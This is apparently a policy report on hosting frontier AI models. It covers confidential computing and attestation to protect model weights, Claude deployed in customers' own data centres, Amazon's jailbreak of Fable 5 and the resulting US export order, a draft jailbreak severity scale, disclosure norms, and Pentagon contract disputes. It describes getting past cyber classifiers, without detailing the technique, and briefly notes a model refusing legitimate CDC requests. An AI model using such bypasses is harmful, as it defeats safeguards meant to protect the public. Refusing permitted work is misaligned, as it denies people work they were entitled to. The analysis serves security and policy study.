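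Anthropic could avoid trusting a host's employees if the host couldn't read the weights on its own machines. *Confidential computing* is a set of techniques for this that normally protect data while a computer is using it, which ordinary encryption can't do.

Suppose Anthropic wants to run a new Claude model in a data centre it doesn't trust. It encrypts the weights and sends only the encrypted copy, which the host can store. The host then starts the serving program inside a *trusted execution environment*, a part of the machine whose memory even the operating system can't read. The hardware calculates a fingerprint of the program and signs it, a step called *attestation*.

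The program sends this signed fingerprint to a key service, a separate system that controls the decryption key. The key service compares it with the fingerprint of the software Anthropic approved. If they match, the service sends the key in a form that only that program can open, and the program decrypts the weights inside the sealed memory. If someone at the host changed even one line of the program, the fingerprint would differ and the service would not send the key. NVIDIA, which makes most of the chips used for AI, describes the same sequence in its blueprint for running other companies' models.

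How well the weights are protected depends largely on who runs the key service. The host's own service is the most convenient choice, but Pattern Labs and Anthropic warn that the host could then technically decrypt the weights, which defeats the purpose. A developer can instead run the key service on its own machines, though this is difficult to build well and depends on a secure connection to the host. It can also put the service inside the sealed environment so that the key never leaves. According to the paper, the research institute RAND effectively requires this last arrangement for its two highest levels of weight security, which are meant for dangerous models that capable governments might try to steal.

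The paper recommends logging every use of the key and, for the riskiest models, disconnecting the key service except when a machine needs to load the weights. This would also let the developer block new copies of a model for reasons other than theft. If Anthropic found a dangerous fault in a model, for example, it could refuse to release the key to the host. Copies already running would presumably continue until they restarted.

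Both companies also need to trust the serving program. The developer can't be sure that a program built by the host alone keeps the weights secret, and if the developer builds it alone, customers can't be sure that it doesn't record their prompts. The paper proposes letting each party read the source code and build the program independently, to check that the results are identical. On Bedrock, AWS operates the serving software, so Anthropic would need this access to AWS's code.

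### The limits of the design

Pattern Labs, a security company now called Irregular, worked with Anthropic on the research behind the paper. They published it in June 2025, a month after Anthropic first applied ASL-3. The paper describes a design and doesn't establish that Anthropic's hosts work this way. *OpenPcc* (2026), which presents an open system for confidential AI, calls the paper a high-level overview with no deployable implementation.

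In the LessWrong exchange, habryka cited the paper against Anthropic, arguing that the company would be unlikely to explain what data centres needed if its partners already had it. This is plausible but not conclusive, since companies also publish advice on things they already do. The paper says that Amazon, Google and Microsoft offered confidential computing with some of the necessary guarantees.

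Pattern Labs and Anthropic acknowledge the design's limits. It protects the weights only while the model is answering requests, so an unprotected backup elsewhere would defeat its purpose. It also treats the AI chip as a single device and doesn't cover the connections between chips, although the largest models run on many chips at once. The host has to guarantee that nobody has stolen the secret its hardware uses to sign fingerprints, because a thief could use it to make altered software look approved.

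Even a well-built system is meant only to make theft uneconomic. The paper takes this aim from an industry group, the Confidential Computing Consortium. The aim is reasonable against ordinary criminals but less reassuring against a government or company for which a leading model would be worth billions. A thief who gets only the encrypted weights can also keep them in the hope that someone later breaks the encryption.

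AWS has added some of the missing parts since the paper appeared. According to AWS (2025), customers could previously lock their own administrators out of a rented machine but could not verify that a machine was set up that way. In September 2025 AWS introduced attestation for rented machines, including those with AI chips. AWS's *Exploring the zero operator access design of Mantle* reports that the parts of Bedrock's Mantle system that handle model weights also produce signed attestations. Saidi's *AWS Nitro Isolation Engine* describes a project to mathematically verify the software that isolates customers sharing a machine.

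These are real improvements, but they protect Anthropic against AWS only if Anthropic itself checks the attestations and controls the keys. They also apply to only one host. Anthropic runs Claude on Google's own AI chips, called TPUs, too, and these did not support confidential computing when elsiejang1 wrote.

### Claude in the customer's building

On December 2, 2026, AWS and Anthropic announced that customers could run Claude inside their own data centres for the first time. The customer provides space and power for the installation, which AWS calls an AI Factory, and AWS installs and operates everything else, according to Amazon's *AWS and Anthropic extend partnership to help even more organizations* (2026). Customers use Claude through Bedrock, as they would in Amazon's cloud, but their prompts and Claude's responses stay in their building. Business Quarter's *AWS expands on-premises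 enterprise AI capabilities* (2026) reports that OpenAI's models are also coming to AI Factories.

The offer is for organisations whose rules require them to keep certain data on their own premises. Amazon said the Turkish bank Akbank, the Brazilian energy group Petrobras and the Brazilian legal technology firm Forlex were "looking to bring" Claude in-house. Wheatley (2026) writes in *AWS and Anthropic bring frontier AI to customers' on-premises environments* that Akbank is already using Claude for customer support and risk management.

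Anthropic had never before allowed Claude to run locally. Amazon says that AWS meets Anthropic's security requirements, and *AWS вперше робить Anthropic Claude доступним локально* (Сизов, 2026) reports that Amazon cited Nitro v7, the new version of its hardware, as one reason Anthropic agreed. Anthropic also has a commercial reason, since many organisations that want to run a model locally would otherwise choose a downloadable one and run it without any developer's involvement.

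The table shows who holds each part of the arrangement. It draws on KIberblick's *Claude on-premises* (2026), a German analysis, and KBY Technologies' *Claude On Premises*, which lists questions customers should ask AWS.

| Part | Who holds it | What is not public |
|---|---|---|
| Hardware | AWS operates it in the customer's building | What happens to it when the contract ends |
| Weights | On that hardware, under AWS's operation | Ownership; no sign that customers may take a copy |
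| Decryption keys | Not public | Whether Anthropic, AWS or the hardware itself controls them |
| Updates | AWS and Anthropic decide which models are available | Who decides when to retire an old version |
| Monitoring | AWS runs the system, but says it can't read the content | Which logs leave the building, and who looks for misuse |

The row on keys matters most for preventing theft. If Anthropic controls the release of the keys, it can stop a suspicious installation from loading the weights. If AWS controls their release, Anthropic relies on AWS much as it does on Bedrock, except that AWS no longer controls physical access to the data centre.

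In an AI Factory, the customer's own guards and electricians work beside the machines, whereas customers of an ordinary AWS data centre never get near them. The customer may also have more to gain from the weights than a technician would. Under the Anthropic employee's final reading of the 2025 policy, a bank's electrician would be among the people Anthropic had promised protection against, having physical access but no authorisation. Pattern Labs and Anthropic had anticipated this use, listing deployment on customers' premises "without sharing the model with the customer" among the purposes of confidential computing.

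Government customers are a harder case. Amazon suggests that agencies across a national AI programme could share an AI Factory. The 2025 security standard excluded state programmes that specifically targeted Anthropic, because the company expected testing to confirm that the model would add little to the harm those programmes could already do. Putting the weights in a government building could therefore give physical access to an attacker the standard did not cover. A friendly government is unlikely to try to steal the weights, but the machines may stay for years, and a less friendly government could take power in that time. The companies can reduce this risk by choosing which customers to serve and which models to offer them. Opus, Sonnet and Haiku are available, while access to the stronger Fable models depends on the country.

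KIberblick reports that customers and AWS can also agree on the nationality and security clearance of the staff who operate an installation. This reduces the risk from AWS's staff but not from the customer's. KIberblick found no independent check of zero operator access in AI Factories, and NCC Group's 2023 review predates Nitro v7. Until someone outside AWS examines the new hardware, Anthropic's confidence in it is the best public evidence that it works.

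### Secret weights and secret prompts

Confidential computing can hide the weights, the customer's prompts, or both. Pattern Labs and Anthropic treat the two protections as separate choices, so a host could protect the weights from theft and still read suspicious requests. AWS already inspects Fable traffic on ordinary Bedrock.

In an AI Factory, AWS promises to protect both. According to KBY Technologies, neither Amazon nor Anthropic can see prompts, answers or uploaded files, which suits a bank with confidential records. But nobody at either company could read a dangerous exchange either, even after a classifier had flagged it. An automated filter could still block requests inside the sealed environment without showing them to anyone, but it isn't public whether Claude's weapons classifiers run there.

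Anthropic's Enterprise Frontier Safeguards would suit this arrangement because the alerts go to the customer. That is also their weakness, since in an AI Factory that serves a government, the only people able to read the evidence might work for the agency under suspicion.

AWS and Anthropic keep more control over a model in an AI Factory than DeepSeek has over a model that anyone can download. An AI Factory stays connected to the AWS services that the customer already uses, and KIberblick found no description of one running entirely offline. AWS can presumably use that connection to deliver a repaired classifier or withdraw a faulty model. Some customers will dislike the connection because it gives the supplier this control. For anyone who needs to keep using a model after the supplier is unwilling or forbidden to continue, KIberblick recommends an open model on their own hardware.

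## Amazon's test of Claude Fable 5 and the export order of June 2026

In June 2026, all users lost access to Claude Fable 5 three days after its release because the US government had restricted who could use it. The government acted after a warning from Amazon, which was Anthropic's investor, host and competitor. Amazon took its test results to Anthropic and then to senior US officials, who had no established procedure for judging them. Microsoft, by contrast, published the results of its Grok 4 tests for its customers.

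### One model in two versions

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview. The Center for AI Safety's *Anthropic Releases Fable, the US Government Restricts it* recounts that Anthropic considered the model too good at finding vulnerabilities (software faults that attackers can exploit) to be safe for general release. The model could also combine several vulnerabilities into a complete attack on its own. Anthropic offered it only through Project Glasswing, a programme in which selected organisations use it to find and repair faults in their own software before attackers discover them.

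*The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) reports that Glasswing began with 12 US technology and financial companies, including Amazon and Microsoft, then added about 40 more US software companies. Anthropic later gave the government a list of 111 further organisations, many of them overseas, which the administration approved. The Washington Post reported that Anthropic then told officials it had added about 50 more. One was a South Korean telecommunications company that the administration suspected of having ties to China. A source close to Anthropic said it had quickly cut off a telecommunications company when the government asked. The expansion still damaged the security agencies' trust in Anthropic, and the National Security Agency (NSA) was pushing for emergency export controls before Fable 5 came out.

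On June 9 Anthropic released a new model in two versions. Mythos 5, which has fewer safeguards, went to a small number of Glasswing partners for defensive work. Fable 5 went to the public, with classifiers that blocked requests that might help with cyberattacks or biological weapons. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Releases Mythos-Like Model Without Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reported that Anthropic passed blocked requests to a less capable model, Claude Opus 4.8. Both versions use the same underlying model, so a large enough gap in Fable 5's safeguards would give the public abilities that Anthropic had reserved for trusted partners.

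To prepare for jailbreak attempts, Anthropic doubled the number of staff working on the safeguards in the month before the launch and set the classifiers to block many requests that were probably harmless. The US government, Britain's AI Security Institute and private companies helped test the safeguards for thousands of hours. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*, none of them found a universal jailbreak, meaning one that opens up a wide range of forbidden abilities. They did find lesser ones. *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), from the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, cites Anthropic's own documentation of the model as showing that the British institute built a jailbreak for single exchanges within hours and extended it to longer tasks within days. It was therefore no surprise that Amazon also found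 a jailbreak.

### From Amazon's test to the withdrawal

Amazon's researchers tested Fable 5 within two days of its release and got past some of its cybersecurity safeguards. Amazon promptly notified Anthropic, according to Herrera and Nolan. Amazon's reason for running the test is unclear, but *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (Nolan, 2026) cites a Politico source who said the government had asked Amazon for feedback on the model.

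On June 11 Andy Jassy, Amazon's chief executive, had a call with White House officials about an unrelated subject. Two people familiar with Amazon told Herrera and Nolan that Jassy mentioned the finding and that the officials encouraged him to take it to Scott Bessent, the Treasury Secretary. Bessent was leading the administration's response to Mythos because of the danger to the financial system. Jassy spoke to him the same day and stressed that he was worried about the hacking abilities of all frontier models, including those from other developers.

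Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* makes Amazon's approach sound more deliberate. It says Amazon called officials that evening to share a report, and at least five other companies called that night or the next morning. CNAS writes that researchers at several companies had jailbroken the model, but Anthropic understood that the government had received only one potential jailbreak. The other companies that called have not published any findings of their own.

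Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent Anthropic the order on June 12, and it arrived at 5:21 p.m. Eastern time. Anthropic had taken both models offline by about 10 p.m. Its other models stayed available.

### Why an order about foreigners removed the models for everyone

Lutnick's letter required Anthropic to get government approval before making either model available to any user abroad or to any foreign national anywhere. US export rules treat giving controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States as an export, known as a "deemed export". The order therefore covered a bank in Toronto, a Canadian engineer working in Seattle, and Anthropic's own foreign employees.

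Anthropic could not reliably check its users' nationality in real time, so it would have risked breaking the law every time it answered someone whose nationality it didn't know. Because the order took effect immediately and Lutnick warned of criminal and civil penalties, Anthropic chose to cut off all users, including Americans.

A cloud host would have made the check harder. If the insurer from the earlier examples uses Fable through Bedrock, AWS knows the company's account, but only the insurer knows which of its claims handlers are foreign nationals. The law firm Greenberg Traurig's guide to the order, *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, advised customers as well as developers to consider whether they needed controls based on users' nationality.

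Some supporters of export controls thought the order was badly designed. Jimmy Goodrich of the University of California told Reuters that it was "not well thought-out" because it stopped even Anthropic's British and Canadian employees from doing research (The Straits Times, *Amazon voiced concerns about Anthropic AI models before US government's crackdown*, 2026). Charlie Bullock, a researcher at the legal institute LawAI, told Herrera and Nolan that the letter relied on powers never designed for AI systems that people use over the internet.

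Anthropic later had to restore the model on Amazon's, Google's and Microsoft's clouds, so it had been withdrawn there too. This shows that a developer and three hosts can remove a model at short notice. It doesn't establish that Anthropic could have made the hosts remove it, because each presumably had its own legal reasons to stop offering it once the government had acted.

### The conflicting accounts

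David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's council of science and technology advisers, gave the administration's fullest public account in a post on June 13. Tom's Hardware's *US government warned Anthropic that Fable 5 had been jailbroken* (2026) reproduces its main points. The only outside reviewer of Amazon's report was Katie Moussouris, who runs the security company Luta Security and built Microsoft's first programme for rewarding people who report vulnerabilities. Anthropic gave her the report and asked for her opinion, which she published in Luta Security's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense*.

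| Source | Did Anthropic refuse a fix? | How serious was the finding? |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | It had 90 minutes and no details of the threat; it disagreed that the models should come down | Minor; other public models could do the same |
| David Sacks | Yes; its chief executive declined either to fix the flaw or to withdraw the model | Serious, because it gave access to a cyberweapon |
| Amazon | No public comment | No public comment; Jassy reported it to officials |
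| Katie Moussouris | There was nothing that anyone could usefully fix | It was no bypass at all, only ordinary defensive work |

Amazon knows more about the test than anyone else, so its silence is unhelpful. Its spokesperson said only that governments often ask large cloud providers for advice on security risks and that Amazon doesn't share the details.

### Whether Anthropic refused a fix

Sacks claimed both that Anthropic refused to withdraw Fable and that it refused to repair it. There is good evidence that it refused to withdraw the model. Anthropic kept Fable running until the order arrived and argued publicly that a narrow jailbreak was no reason to recall a product used by hundreds of millions of people. *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) also cites a Politico report that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, resisted requests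 to take Fable off the market voluntarily.

It is less clear whether Anthropic refused to fix the flaw. It later spent up to two weeks training a new classifier and reviewing the evidence with the government, so it could not have delivered a fix in 90 minutes. It could have promised to start on one, but the published accounts don't establish whether it did. A source familiar with the government's thinking told Axios that the order would never have happened if Anthropic had moved to fix the flaw or pause access, and that the company had been "overly confident".

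They also disagree about how much warning Anthropic had. An official told Axios the administration had spent hours early on Friday, June 12, trying to persuade Anthropic to pull the model. Anthropic's side says the government called at 1 p.m. with its deadline, and that nobody had told the company before then that the release was a national security threat. Both accounts could be true if the earlier conversations were about a technical flaw and officials called it a threat only at the end.

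Anthropic complained about the lack of detail, but Moussouris's account implies that she had Amazon's report before the order, so Anthropic must have had it too. It therefore knew about the flaw, even if the government hadn't explained why it was so alarmed. Asking an independent expert was a sensible way for Anthropic to check its own judgement, but Kahn (2026), writing in Fortune, relays an Axios report that the administration regarded Moussouris as a "radical Democrat" and that consulting her may have made matters worse. Her politics don't affect whether she was right about the software, but the government was already in a dispute with Anthropic over military contracts, and officials were unlikely to accept a reviewer the company had chosen.

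### What the bypass yielded

Anthropic reported in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that Amazon's technique had led Fable to identify a number of vulnerabilities and to write code showing how to exploit one of them. The June 12 statement had mentioned only the vulnerabilities, which Anthropic described as minor and already known.

Anthropic then gave the same tasks to weaker models. Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 all found the same vulnerabilities. At least eight models, including the small and cheap Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce the same exploit demonstration. Anthropic concluded that the technique had exposed none of the abilities that set Mythos apart.

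The comparison is good evidence that what Amazon's researchers obtained was harmless, but weaker evidence about what someone else might have obtained with the same technique. According to Moussouris, the researchers used published software with known faults and new software in which they had planted faults. If those faults were easy to find, weak and strong models would probably do equally well. A harder test would have checked whether the technique led Fable to faults that only Mythos can find. Anthropic is confident that it wouldn't have, but its published comparison covers only Amazon's examples.

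The government was more concerned about the abilities behind Fable's safeguards. An official told Axios that other models were not national security threats because they fell short of Mythos's level. On this view, it hardly matters that GPT-5.5 could find the same faults, because it has no stronger abilities to unlock, whereas someone who had got past Fable's safeguards once might get further the next time. That is a reasonable cause for worry but a weaker reason for an immediate recall, because it would apply to any jailbreak of Fable, however small, and Anthropic had said at the launch that some jailbreaks were inevitable.

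Moussouris denied that there had been a bypass. She argued that the researchers had made the kind of request that defenders make every day, and that a model that refused it would be worse at repairing software. According to Kahn, about 100 security professionals signed an open letter asking the government to lift the order. Moussouris believed she was the only outside expert who had read Amazon's report, so the other signatures support the general point that many models can find software faults more than they support any judgement about Amazon's finding.

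After the model returned, Anthropic published a list of what Fable's classifiers are meant to stop. The list includes writing exploits, under a category called "high-risk dual use". Anthropic expects to block this category for Fable because attackers and security professionals both do such work and the classifier can't tell them apart. Amazon therefore found a real failure in at least the one case where Fable wrote an exploit, even if the exploit was too simple to be dangerous.

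Nolan cites a Semafor report that the government suspected a group linked to China of having already used the jailbreak. In Tom's Hardware's account of the same report, the suspicion was that such a group had gained access to Mythos. The claim is hard to assess because these accounts differ and Semafor didn't know what evidence the government had. Anthropic said that officials had not raised Chinese access to Mythos when they discussed the jailbreak.

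### The new classifier and its cost

Anthropic trained a new classifier to recognise the behaviour described in Amazon's report. It blocks the technique in more than 99% of cases, and Anthropic says the few answers that get through are not detailed enough to help an attacker. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which tests AI models, examined the safeguards before and after the change. According to Anthropic, CAISI agreed that both versions were extraordinarily strong.

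The classifier also flags more harmless requests during ordinary programming and debugging. Anthropic did not publish a figure for these false alarms, so outsiders cannot judge how well the classifier separates harmful requests from harmless ones. A classifier that blocked every request about software would also stop Amazon's technique in more than 99% of cases. Moussouris had predicted that any fix would weaken the model for defenders, and wrote after the model returned that the country was still slowing defenders down.

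When the classifier blocks a request, Claude Opus 4.8 answers instead. Anthropic's tests had found that Opus 4.8 could identify the same vulnerabilities and write the same exploit, so the new classifier may have done little to stop anyone from getting the results Amazon got. It is more useful against someone who would have used the technique as a first step towards Fable's stronger abilities. The government was concerned about this, but Anthropic considered the concern unfounded.

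### The return and the promises to the government

On June 26 the government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to more than 100 US companies and federal agencies. It lifted the controls on both models on June 30, and Fable returned to Anthropic's own services worldwide the next day. Customers of the three clouds had to wait longer. Anthropic promised to restore their access "as quickly as possible" but gave no date. A bank that used Fable only through Bedrock therefore depended on Anthropic, AWS and the Commerce Department to regain access.

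Anthropic made four commitments when the controls ended:

- It will give selected government bodies early access to models that significantly advance abilities relevant to national security, and to the safeguards that come with them, so that they can test both before release.
- It will investigate significant jailbreaks quickly, notify the government and share the new safeguards for testing. It will also share its reports on attackers before publishing them, and take part in a government clearinghouse for vulnerabilities.
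- It will set up teams and reserve computing power for joint research with the government.
- It will work with the government and other developers on a shared, voluntary standard for security and testing.

Early testing might not have prevented the June order. The government had already helped test Fable's safeguards, and a source close to Anthropic told Axios that officials knew the release date and did not object. The promise to report jailbreaks would probably have made more difference, because the administration would have heard about Amazon's finding from Anthropic, with an explanation, before or when it heard from Jassy. But these promises come from one developer, and although Amazon, Google and Microsoft agreed to help draft a severity scale, none of them promised to report jailbreaks they find to anyone.

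### A scale for jailbreaks

Developers and governments had no agreed way to describe how severe a jailbreak is, so one side could call Amazon's finding trivial while the other called it a threat to the nation. In early July, Anthropic published a draft of the Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) scale, which it is developing with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other Glasswing partners. The scale has five levels: CJS-0 (informational), CJS-1 (low), CJS-2 (medium), CJS-3 (high) and CJS-4 (critical). Each level is meant to be several times more serious than the one below it.

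Whoever scores a jailbreak rates it on four criteria:

1. *Capability gain* is how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond tools that are already available, including other AI models. The top score is for output at the level of a human expert, with severe consequences if someone misuses it.
2. *Breadth* is how many different targets or kinds of attack the same technique works on. A technique that works on a single vulnerability scores zero.
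3. *Ease of weaponization* is how little effort and skill it takes to turn the technique into a working attack.
4. *Discoverability* is how easily an attacker could learn the technique. A published one gets the full score, and one that a trusted researcher keeps confidential gets zero.

The scores add up to a provisional level. The scorer can raise it, for example if no fix is likely soon or if one of the outputs is alarming in itself, but can't lower it. A zero for capability gain ends the process and makes the jailbreak CJS-0, whatever its other qualities.

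Anthropic illustrates this with Log4Shell, a vulnerability disclosed in December 2021. A jailbreak that led a model to discover it that month, when no other tool could, would have been serious, but the same jailbreak would score zero today because every scanner detects Log4Shell. This is a sensible way to measure the harm that one jailbreak adds, but the standard gets looser as the industry advances. If five developers release equally capable models with equally weak safeguards, each can cite the other four models to report that a jailbreak of its own adds no capability.

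### Amazon's finding on the scale

The administration never scored Amazon's finding, and the scale did not exist when it issued the order. The table applies the scale to each side's description of the events.

| Criterion | Anthropic's account | The government's account |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | Zero, because weaker models matched the results | High, because the bypass led to Mythos's abilities |
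| Breadth | Not scored | High if it opened up those abilities generally, which nobody has demonstrated |
| Ease of weaponization | Not scored | Uncertain; the technique was simple, but Amazon's researchers also did some work by hand |
| Discoverability | Not scored | Zero on June 12, while the report was confidential; much higher once the press described it |
| Likely level | CJS-0 | CJS-3 or CJS-4 |

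The two results are at opposite ends of the scale because of a single judgement about capability gain. The scale would not have settled the argument in June, but it would have shown both sides that they should test the technique on hard targets and compare Fable's results with those of other models.

If the government's account is right, some of the arguments that Anthropic's side used to play down the finding would raise its score. Anthropic's officials told the administration that the jailbreak was relatively simple, but simplicity would have made it worse if it had opened up dangerous abilities. Moussouris thought that nobody could meaningfully fix the behaviour, and on Anthropic's scale the lack of a fix is a reason to raise the level.

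It also matters who does the scoring, because a developer has an obvious interest in scoring its own jailbreaks low. Anthropic designed the scale soon after a dispute in which it had argued that other models could do the same. Under the scale, a zero for capability gain ends the scoring, which makes that argument decisive, though the rule may well be right. Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* (2026) warns that a scale owned by the companies it grades will lack credibility, and suggests moving it to an independent body such as OWASP, which publishes widely used lists of software risks. Adding Amazon, Microsoft and Google as co-authors of the scale only partly answers this objection, since they sell the models too.

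Resilient Cyber draws a second lesson from CVSS, the scale that the software industry has used for almost 20 years to grade vulnerabilities. CVSS rates a fault without accounting for where the software runs or whether attackers are exploiting it. The draft jailbreak scale also gives the same score to a jailbreak of a shop's help desk as to a jailbreak of an agent that can change a power company's systems. The developer often doesn't know which kind of system a customer has built. The host may know more, and the customer certainly does, so both would need to help decide how urgently to respond.

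CNAS proposed four criteria on June 26, before Anthropic published the draft, and three of them resemble Anthropic's. The fourth, "depth", is whether a jailbreak works only in a single exchange or also through a long conversation or an agent's extended task. This would be a useful addition because a serious cyberattack usually takes many steps, so a jailbreak that fails after the first answer is much less dangerous.

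### Whom a partner should tell

A researcher who finds a fault in ordinary software normally tells the company that made it, allows a few months for a repair, and then publishes. An organisation called CERT/CC has coordinated such disclosures since 1988, so that a company can't suppress a report indefinitely. AI has no equivalent system. *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* (Barton-Cooper and Gleave, 2026) found that Google DeepMind, xAI's successor SpaceXAI and Meta exclude jailbreaks from their reporting programmes. OpenAI and Anthropic accept reports about biological, chemical and similar weapons but require researchers to sign confidentiality agreements.

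There are good reasons to tell the developer first. Only the developer can retrain the model, and it usually controls the design of the classifiers. Every additional person who knows about a jailbreak also makes a leak more likely. In June the developer was evidently willing to listen, since it read Amazon's report and sought a second opinion. A government that reacts too strongly may also discourage future reports. Ben Murphy of the Institute for Progress, quoted by Nolan, warned that the order could make developers less open with the government. The order could also make hosts less open, since they may not want to set off another shutdown.

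A developer has a financial interest in concluding that a jailbreak is minor, and it may ignore a report of one. Barton-Cooper emailed xAI in October 2025 with evidence of a universal jailbreak that produced instructions for a chemical weapon, and received only an automatic reply. Barton-Cooper and Gleave also describe developers that listen but dispute the severity and set their own deadlines. A government can test the same technique on other companies' models and warn likely targets, such as banks, which a developer may be reluctant to do.

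The best answer is to tell the developer and the government at the same time, as Barton-Cooper and Gleave recommend. They want an independent clearinghouse to grade each report against a common standard, then notify every affected developer and the relevant government bodies under a temporary embargo. The embargo would give developers time to fix the flaw before anyone publishes it. They would also change confidentiality agreements so that researchers can always inform the government. Contracts between developers and hosts should include the same exception, because a general confidentiality clause could otherwise prevent a host from reporting a flaw in a model it sells.

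Amazon did tell both within about two days, so the problem in June was more how the information arrived than whom Amazon told. A chief executive described a technical finding to the Treasury Secretary by phone, and the Commerce Department acted about a day later. CNAS proposes that CAISI and the NSA run a permanent process to receive reports, reproduce the jailbreak, test it on other companies' models, judge its severity and recommend a proportionate response. Responses would range from a fix, through identity checks, to ending public access in the worst cases.

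Such a process can be quick. By the evening of June 12, Anthropic had already checked that GPT-5.5 could match what was in the report. CAISI could have repeated that check the same day and then run the harder test that Anthropic's comparison left out. Alarming results would have given the government a much stronger case for the order. Otherwise, it could have asked for a new classifier while Fable stayed online.

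After the order, Anthropic opened a channel for reporting cyber jailbreaks in Fable. Anyone can report jailbreaks without signing a confidentiality agreement, publish their findings after coordinating the timing with Anthropic, and tell other developers whose models have the same weakness. Barton-Cooper and Gleave praise the channel but point out that it pays nothing and doesn't cover biological or chemical weapons. They suspect that Anthropic was more open about cyber jailbreaks because it was under pressure.

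### Investor, host and competitor

Amazon had conflicting interests. Its stake in Anthropic could lose value if the government crippled the company's best product, but Amazon also sold its own models and could gain from the same event. As a host, it had customers who wanted Fable, but attackers might use Fable against its cloud. Amazon's motive therefore cannot be inferred from its interests. Herrera and Nolan found it unclear whether Jassy expected export controls, though he almost certainly knew how badly Anthropic and the administration got on. Some Amazon employees joked that their company had "snitched".

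None of this affects whether Amazon should have reported the flaw. A jailbreak is equally dangerous whether a rival or a partner finds it, and a host with skilled researchers and early access is well placed to find one. If anything, Amazon's investment strengthens the case for a duty to report, because an investor has more to gain from keeping quiet.

Amazon competes with Anthropic, so its opinion that a Claude model is dangerous is worth little without evidence that others can check. Amazon should therefore send its report in writing to people who can repeat the test, and include a statement of its interests. Because both companies have a stake in the result, neither should grade the severity of jailbreaks in Claude.

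A fixed duty to report would also protect Amazon. Amazon now decides whether to test a model, whether to report what it finds and whether to mention it to a minister, so people will look for a motive in each decision. If every host had to send any finding above a certain level to the developer and CAISI within a day, reports would be routine and nobody could reasonably call them snitching, while a host that kept quiet to protect its investment would be breaking a rule.

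Amazon controls what it sells on Bedrock, so it could also have suspended Fable there without government involvement while Anthropic examined the report. The published accounts describe Amazon's calls to officials in some detail but don't mention a suspension before the order. Suspending Fable on Bedrock would have annoyed Amazon's customers and left the model available elsewhere. But it would have been a proportionate step for a host that believed the flaw was dangerous, and it would have been stronger evidence to officials than a phone call that Amazon took its finding seriously.

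## Military contracts for hosted models, 2024–2026

The US military gets Claude through other companies' platforms, much as an insurance company does, but Anthropic sees even less of how the military uses it. In early 2026, months before the export order on Fable 5, the Pentagon and Anthropic clashed over limits on what the military could do with the model. Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing those limits.

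### From Anthropic to the analyst

Anthropic described its first arrangements in *Expanding access to Claude for government* in June 2024. It offered Claude through AWS marketplaces that met government security standards. It also wrote exceptions to its usage policy that let selected agencies use Claude for legally authorised foreign intelligence analysis, such as identifying covert influence campaigns or giving early warning of military activity. It kept its other restrictions, including those on censorship and on designing or using weapons.

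That November, Anthropic and Palantir, which sells data-analysis software to governments, announced that defence and intelligence agencies could use Claude 3 and 3.5 inside Palantir's AI Platform on AWS. According to Maginative's *Anthropic, Palantir, and AWS Partner to Bring Claude AI Models*, Claude would run in a Palantir environment that the Pentagon had accredited at Impact Level 6. *Anthropic teams up with Palantir and AWS to sell AI* explains that systems at that level can hold information classified up to "secret". An analyst would put a question to Palantir's software, which would pass it to Claude on AWS's cloud.

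Anthropic's restrictions applied to the military through the terms that its platform partners accepted. Anthropic's *Usage Policy* allows the company to adapt those restrictions for a government customer. ConductAtlas' *Government Customer Contract Carve-Out* objects that Anthropic alone judges whether the remaining safeguards are adequate. Anthropic's surveillance rules had frustrated agencies without an exception, including the FBI, the Secret Service and the immigration authorities, according to a report cited in Gizmodo's *Anthropic Wants to Be the One Good AI Company in Trump's America*.

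The Pentagon began using Claude Gov, Anthropic's set of models for national security customers, in March 2025. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California described the models in its *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), a ruling in one of Anthropic's lawsuits. Claude Gov's monitoring only records risk scores, which Anthropic cannot see, while the commercial version's monitoring can sometimes intervene. Anthropic also can't read the military's prompts, or change or shut down a model once it is in use.

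Before the military uses a new version of Claude, the cloud providers and the Pentagon test it, partly with prompts that imitate real tasks. Anthropic doesn't supervise the tests. None of the providers has publicly promised to do the same routine testing for businesses.

The adapted models also avoided a problem with the commercial version, which in 2025 refused some legitimate requests from the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. Anthropic had to work with its partners and the government to make the model usable for those requests.

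### The demand for "any lawful use"

By January 2026 the military's version of the usage policy allowed foreign intelligence analysis, offensive cyber operations and some intelligence collection. It had always forbidden mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, which roughly means letting AI kill without human control.

In autumn 2025, the Pentagon began discussing a new deployment with Anthropic on GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's own platform. It told Anthropic to replace all its restrictions with permission for "all lawful uses", which would also extend to contractors and subcontractors. Anthropic gave up most of the restrictions but kept two of them. On January 9, 2026, Pete Hegseth, the Secretary of War (the administration's name for the Secretary of Defense), ordered officials to put "any lawful use" language into every contract for AI services.

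Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said Anthropic excluded autonomous warfare because Claude was not reliable enough for it and a mistake could be grave. On surveillance, Anthropic argued that existing law was not written to address what AI made possible. Amodei offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier if it found these exclusions unacceptable.

According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), media reports in the court record claimed that Anthropic had raised concerns with Palantir about its technology's role in the capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, on January 3. Anthropic suggested this was a misunderstanding, and Amodei told the Pentagon that the company did not object to the use. Emil Michael, the under secretary negotiating with Anthropic, nevertheless wrote that the episode raised doubts about whether the company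 might disable its software.

On February 24 Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to accept the new terms. If it refused, he would label it a "supply chain risk", a designation that lets the government exclude a supplier it considers a security danger. He also warned that he might use the Defense Production Act to compel Anthropic to supply Claude without restrictions. The two threats are hard to reconcile, since the first implies that Claude endangers national security and the second implies that it is essential to it.

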